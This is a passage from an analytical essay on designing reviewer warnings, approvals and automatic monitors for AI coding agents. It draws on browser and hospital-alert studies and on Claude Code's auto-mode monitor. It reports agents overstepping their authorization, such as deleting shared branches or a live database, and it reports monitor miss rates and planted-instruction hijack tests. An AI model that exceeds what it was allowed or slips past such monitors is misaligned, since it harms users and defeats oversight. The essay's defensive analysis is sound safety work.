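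The second version takes longer to read, and it would lose much of its value if it appeared fifty times a day or looked like every other permission request. A company could test whether it is worth the extra time by showing each version to half of its reviewers, with a mix of harmful and harmless test commands, and counting how many harmful commands each group approves and how many harmless ones it rejects.

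## When a warning should block the change

Even a well-written warning doesn't stop a change if the reviewer clicks "Approve." A company can make approval harder, give the decision to a colleague, or automate it. The table lists the main options, starting with the one that leaves the most discretion to the reviewer who was warned.

| Option | What it takes for a flagged action to go ahead |
|---|---|
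| **Notice** | Nothing, because the work continues unless someone objects |
| **Interruption** | The reviewer chooses to continue |
| **Required reason** | The reviewer chooses to continue and gives a reason |
| **Second reviewer** | Another person agrees |
| **Hard stop** | The person warned cannot let it go ahead |
| **Automatic decision** | Software decides, usually without asking anyone |

Options that stop more sabotage tend to block more legitimate work too. Most of the evidence about them comes from web browsers and hospitals.

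### Notices and interruptions

*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) tested browser warnings on 60 people who thought they were in a study of online shopping. Participants bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own accounts and credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent them a fake email in the store's name, with a link to a copy of its login page.

| Warning | People who entered personal information |
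|---|---|
| **None** | 9 of 10 |
| **Internet Explorer, passive** | 9 of 10 |
| **Internet Explorer, active** | 9 of 20 |
| **Firefox, active** | 0 of 20 |

The passive warning was a small box that could take five seconds to appear and offered no choices. Typing dismissed it, and two people never knew it had appeared. Some who read it ignored it because they didn't know what to do.

Both active warnings halted the task and made people choose between leaving and continuing, so interruption alone can't explain why Firefox's warning worked much better than Internet Explorer's. Internet Explorer's warning looked like the browser's more common warning about website certificates. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group, and people who recognized a warning were more likely to ignore it. Participants used their usual browser,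 so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

Two people believed Internet Explorer's warning but thought the danger must be minor. One of them "figured it couldn't be that bad" because the browser still let people continue. People can take an override button as a sign that overriding is fairly safe.

Two other participants closed the window without reading anything, tried the link again four or five times, and decided the website was broken. The warning still protected them, which Egelman and colleagues call "failing safely." A permission request also fails safely, because the command doesn't run until someone answers. But if a project merges changes automatically once the tests pass, a change can merge before anyone reads the warning comment on it.

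### Alerts graded by severity

One way to interrupt people less is to save the strongest warnings for the worst dangers. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) used 71,350 alerts from a single year to compare two hospitals whose prescribing software relied on the same service to detect dangerous drug combinations. One hospital's software displayed all alerts alike, while the other's displayed them differently by severity, with a hard stop for the most severe.

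| Share of alerts that clinicians heeded | Graded alerts | Ungraded alerts |
|---|---|---|
| **Most severe** | 100% | 34% |
| **Moderately severe** | 29% | 10% |
| **All** | 29% | 10% |

The 100% compliance reflects the hard stop, which gave clinicians no way to go ahead. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence that grading helps, since clinicians heeded them almost three times as often where the software graded them. Perhaps they took an alert more seriously when it looked different from the trivial ones. But the two hospitals may have differed in other ways, and Paterno and colleagues measured only whether clinicians complied, not whether complying was the right decision.

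The yellow and red alarms described earlier showed how likely a fault was, whereas these alerts showed how much harm a fault could do. A command may be unlikely to leak customer records but cause severe harm if it does, so the decision to block it should depend on both likelihood and severity.

### Reasons, colleagues and accountability

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan required more than a reason for overriding some drug alerts. If an alert concerned a drug combination that the official labeling warns against, doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, and then select a reason. They still overrode 111 of 170 alerts (65%) and nearly always selected "others" as the reason, according to *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015).

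The doctors weren't necessarily careless. Nasuhara and colleagues checked the patients' records and found no harm from the combinations, although with only 111 overrides, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 2.7%. Many of these doctors probably knew about the interaction and had decided that the patient needed both drugs, but the menu of reasons didn't capture that. In a coding tool, a free-text reason might be more informative, if someone reads it.

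The hospital recorded when pharmacists issued passwords but not whether they discussed the drugs, so it's unclear how much a second opinion contributed. A large teaching hospital where pharmacists reviewed overrides afterward provides better evidence. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers there overrode 88.2% of 38,409 very severe alerts between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists made a recommendation in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so about one in 40 reviewed overrides led to an accepted change. Pharmacists may have made few recommendations because many of the alerts were false.

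A second person who shares the task may add much less. In the flying task described earlier, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found no clear benefit from working in pairs.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two work independently. Suppose one reviewer refuses half of all correctly flagged changes. Adding an equally good, independent reviewer would raise that to 75%. But if each is less careful because the other will also look, and refuses only 30%, together they refuse 51%, which is hardly better than one careful person. If the first reviewer still refuses half, but the second sees the first one's approval and refuses only a tenth of the remaining sabotage, the total is 55%. Companies could reduce these problems by hiding the first decision from the second reviewer and asking that person a specific question, such as whether a client asked for the data.

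Holding reviewers accountable would be cheaper than hiring more of them. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried this with professional pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots may already feel responsible for their aircraft, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on people who feel less responsible for their work. Students in Skitka's study who felt less responsible made more errors, but that correlation doesn't show that holding them accountable would have reduced their errors. Accountability is also harder to apply to sabotage, because most reviewers would never have a mistake to answer for unless the company planted tests.

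### A hard stop that delayed treatment

In a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a much stronger alert. It warned against combining warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that makes dangerous bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the software blocked an order for the combination unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop."

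Nearly 2,000 clinicians were randomly assigned to either the new alert or the hospitals' usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians with the new alert went ten minutes without reordering the drug after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the other group.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the new-alert group had waited too long for a drug they needed. None of them came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that giving other patients the usual procedure would be unethical.

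The alert correctly flagged a dangerous interaction between the drugs, but some patients, including some with HIV, need both. Whether a hard stop is justified depends on the share of blocked actions that should not go ahead, which can be much lower than the share of warnings that are factually correct. In the billing example, the monitor may correctly report that a command sends customer records outside the company, but a contract with an outside auditor may require the transfer.

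Other medical evidence supports alerts but shows why blocking is risky. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and nearly all reported better prescribing. But in one, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in 11 justified acting before the patient's next regular visit. The others were irrelevant or flagged problems doctors were already managing. A hard stop on every such alert would hold up ten treatments for each one that needed changing.

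### When a hard stop is justified

Compared with letting every flagged action run, blocking them all is worthwhile when

predictive value × loss averted > (1 − predictive value) × cost of blocking legitimate work

Usually, though, the alternative is to ask a reviewer, who would refuse some of the harmful actions anyway. The benefit of a hard stop is then the harm from sabotage the reviewer would have approved, plus the time saved on the review. Its cost is the legitimate work that the reviewer would have let through. A hard stop is better when

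predictive value × share of sabotage the reviewer would approve × loss averted + cost of a review > (1 − predictive value) × share of harmless actions the reviewer would approve × cost of blocking one

The table shows how much a needless block can cost, on average, before a reviewer becomes the better choice. The figures are for a hypothetical reviewer who refuses half of the sabotage and approves every harmless action, and whose time costs $10 per warning.

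| Predictive value | Sabotage would cost $1,000 | Sabotage would cost $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| **0.4%** | $12 | $2,000 |
| **4.3%** | $33 | $22,500 |
| **47%** | $460 | $443,000 |

The example monitor's warnings are correct 4.3% of the time. At that rate, a hard stop on commands that could leak the customer records makes sense if a needless block costs less than about $22,500. Hard stops are easier to justify when reviewers miss more of the sabotage. If the reviewer refused 90% of it instead of half, the limit would fall to $4,500.

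Most needless blocks waste only a few minutes, but the average cost must include the rare ones that do more harm, like the delayed treatments in the warfarin trial. Suppose one needless block in 1,000 delays the repair of a failed system and costs $500,000. That alone adds $500 to the average cost, which is more than any of the limits for a $1,000 loss. For a $1 million loss, a hard stop would still be worthwhile in all three rows.

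A company can make a needless block less harmful by letting someone other than the developer lift it. If a security engineer is always on call to release a blocked command within ten minutes, the developer still can't dismiss the warning, but an urgent repair doesn't have to wait until morning. The engineer needs enough time and information to judge the request, or they will end up approving requests without checking them.

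### What Claude Code decides automatically

Blocking an agent is usually less disruptive than blocking a person. Anthropic says a false alarm in Claude Code's auto mode typically leads to one retry. If a retry costs $1 and the harm would cost $1,000, blocking is better than letting the action run when more than about 0.1% of the monitor's warnings are correct.

The monitor applies more than 20 default rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. It is supposed to judge what a command would do, even if the agent has put the harmful part in a separate script. It also treats anything the user has not authorized as forbidden. In one case from the company's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in the codebase), and the agent tried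 to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block that because the user may have meant only the local copies.

The monitor is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even when the user asks, and companies can add their own prohibitions. According to Anthropic, a user who still wants to take a prohibited action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

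After repeated blocks, the software returns to manual approval, or ends the session if no user is present. Returning to manual approval sends some of the most suspicious sessions to people who approve nearly every request. Showing these people a list of what the monitor blocked and why would give them a reason to look more closely.

Anthropic had Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, test the monitor by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the monitor more context, such as whether a codebase was public, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved monitor caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Apollo had shared.

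A second test provides less evidence about the monitor. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions, and none succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. However, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against the same models with permission checks switched off, so the monitor had almost nothing to stop.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, and takes this as evidence that the feature is working. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's tests, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

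### Why the flagged sessions are not a trial

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier, serious unintended harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). The gap also appeared at every other severity level Anthropic tested, so it doesn't depend on how the company defined "serious."

Users chose whether to use auto mode and were not randomly assigned to it. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, as noted earlier, but they may also have been more cautious, which would make manual approval look better than it is.

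Anthropic also doesn't report how often its safety system flagged each kind of session. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm in flagged sessions would affect 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. The ranking reverses whenever the system flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen if a blocked attempt is enough to get a session flagged, because many flagged auto mode sessions would then contain an attempt but no harm. The system could also flag both kinds equally often, and then the original comparison would be about right.

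Anthropic could settle the question by randomly assigning new users to one mode or the other and counting cases of serious harm in all their sessions. If such harm occurred in 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and auto mode halved that rate, the company would need about 47,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With this many users, it could collect those sessions quickly, but it would need users' consent to examine them.

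### Whether to take people out of routine decisions

The main argument for automatic decisions is that people make routine ones badly, as Anthropic's testers did. Many users had switched the checks off, and for them the realistic alternative to auto mode is no check at all. With fewer routine requests, people should have more attention for the important ones, though they might use it for other work.

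The strongest evidence on the other side is the kind of mistake the monitor makes. In most of the missed overeager actions that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so they could easily correct many of these errors if they were paying attention.

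Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a May 2026 survey of 21 agent systems, argues more generally for keeping people involved, because even a better model can't always work out what the user wants when the necessary information may exist only in the user's head. It also warns that if one model guards another, an attacker may be able to manipulate both. Anthropic tries to prevent this by not showing its monitor the web pages and files that the agent reads, but the monitor then has less information. For example, if an agent cancels a particular job on a shared computer, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

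The survey's argument from industry practice is weaker. As of April 2026, all 21 systems kept people involved in some way, through approvals, written rules or limits on what the agent could access. The survey takes this as evidence that people are more reliable than models, but companies may have kept people involved for other reasons, such as legal liability. The practice is also already changing, since Anthropic made a model the default judge of most risky actions in August.

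Automatic decisions could also leave people out of practice. A developer who sees a request only after several blocks has judged few ordinary ones and may not know what a normal command looks like in that project. Evidence that people lose such skills by working with agents is still limited, as described earlier. Approving 97% of requests, often without reading them, probably gives people little practice either.

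### Alternatives to asking every time

A common way to reduce permission requests is to put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can work freely, and ask the user only when the agent needs something outside. The survey cites Anthropic's report that this reduced requests by 84%. But a sandbox doesn't protect anything the agent can reach from inside it. The survey traces a July 2025 incident, in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, to a sandbox that gave the agent access to that database.

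Some tools ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Users seem to take plans more seriously, but approving a plan offers little protection if the agent later departs from it. Other tools let the user choose "always allow," which was the most common way to reduce requests in the 21 systems surveyed. Each choice lets the agent do more without asking from then on, and only two of the systems offered any way to narrow those permissions again.

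*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* favors adjusting the approval request to the risk. RTBAS, a research system, runs low-risk actions automatically and leaves the rest to the user. In its tests, RTBAS stopped every targeted attack and completed only 2% less of its ordinary work. None of the 21 systems had adopted the full approach by April 2026, although the code editor Cursor lets administrators choose whether to allow an action, warn about it, require extra verification or refuse it.

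For the billing project, a company could combine these options. It could let the agent run tests in a sandbox without asking anyone. A suspicious line in the report's code could get a comment that someone must resolve before the change merges, since the code has no effect before then. A flagged change to the live database could go to a second reviewer who hasn't seen the developer's decision. The company could block any command that would send customer records to an unknown address, because the loss would be large and irreversible, and keep an engineer on call in case the auditor really is waiting for the file.
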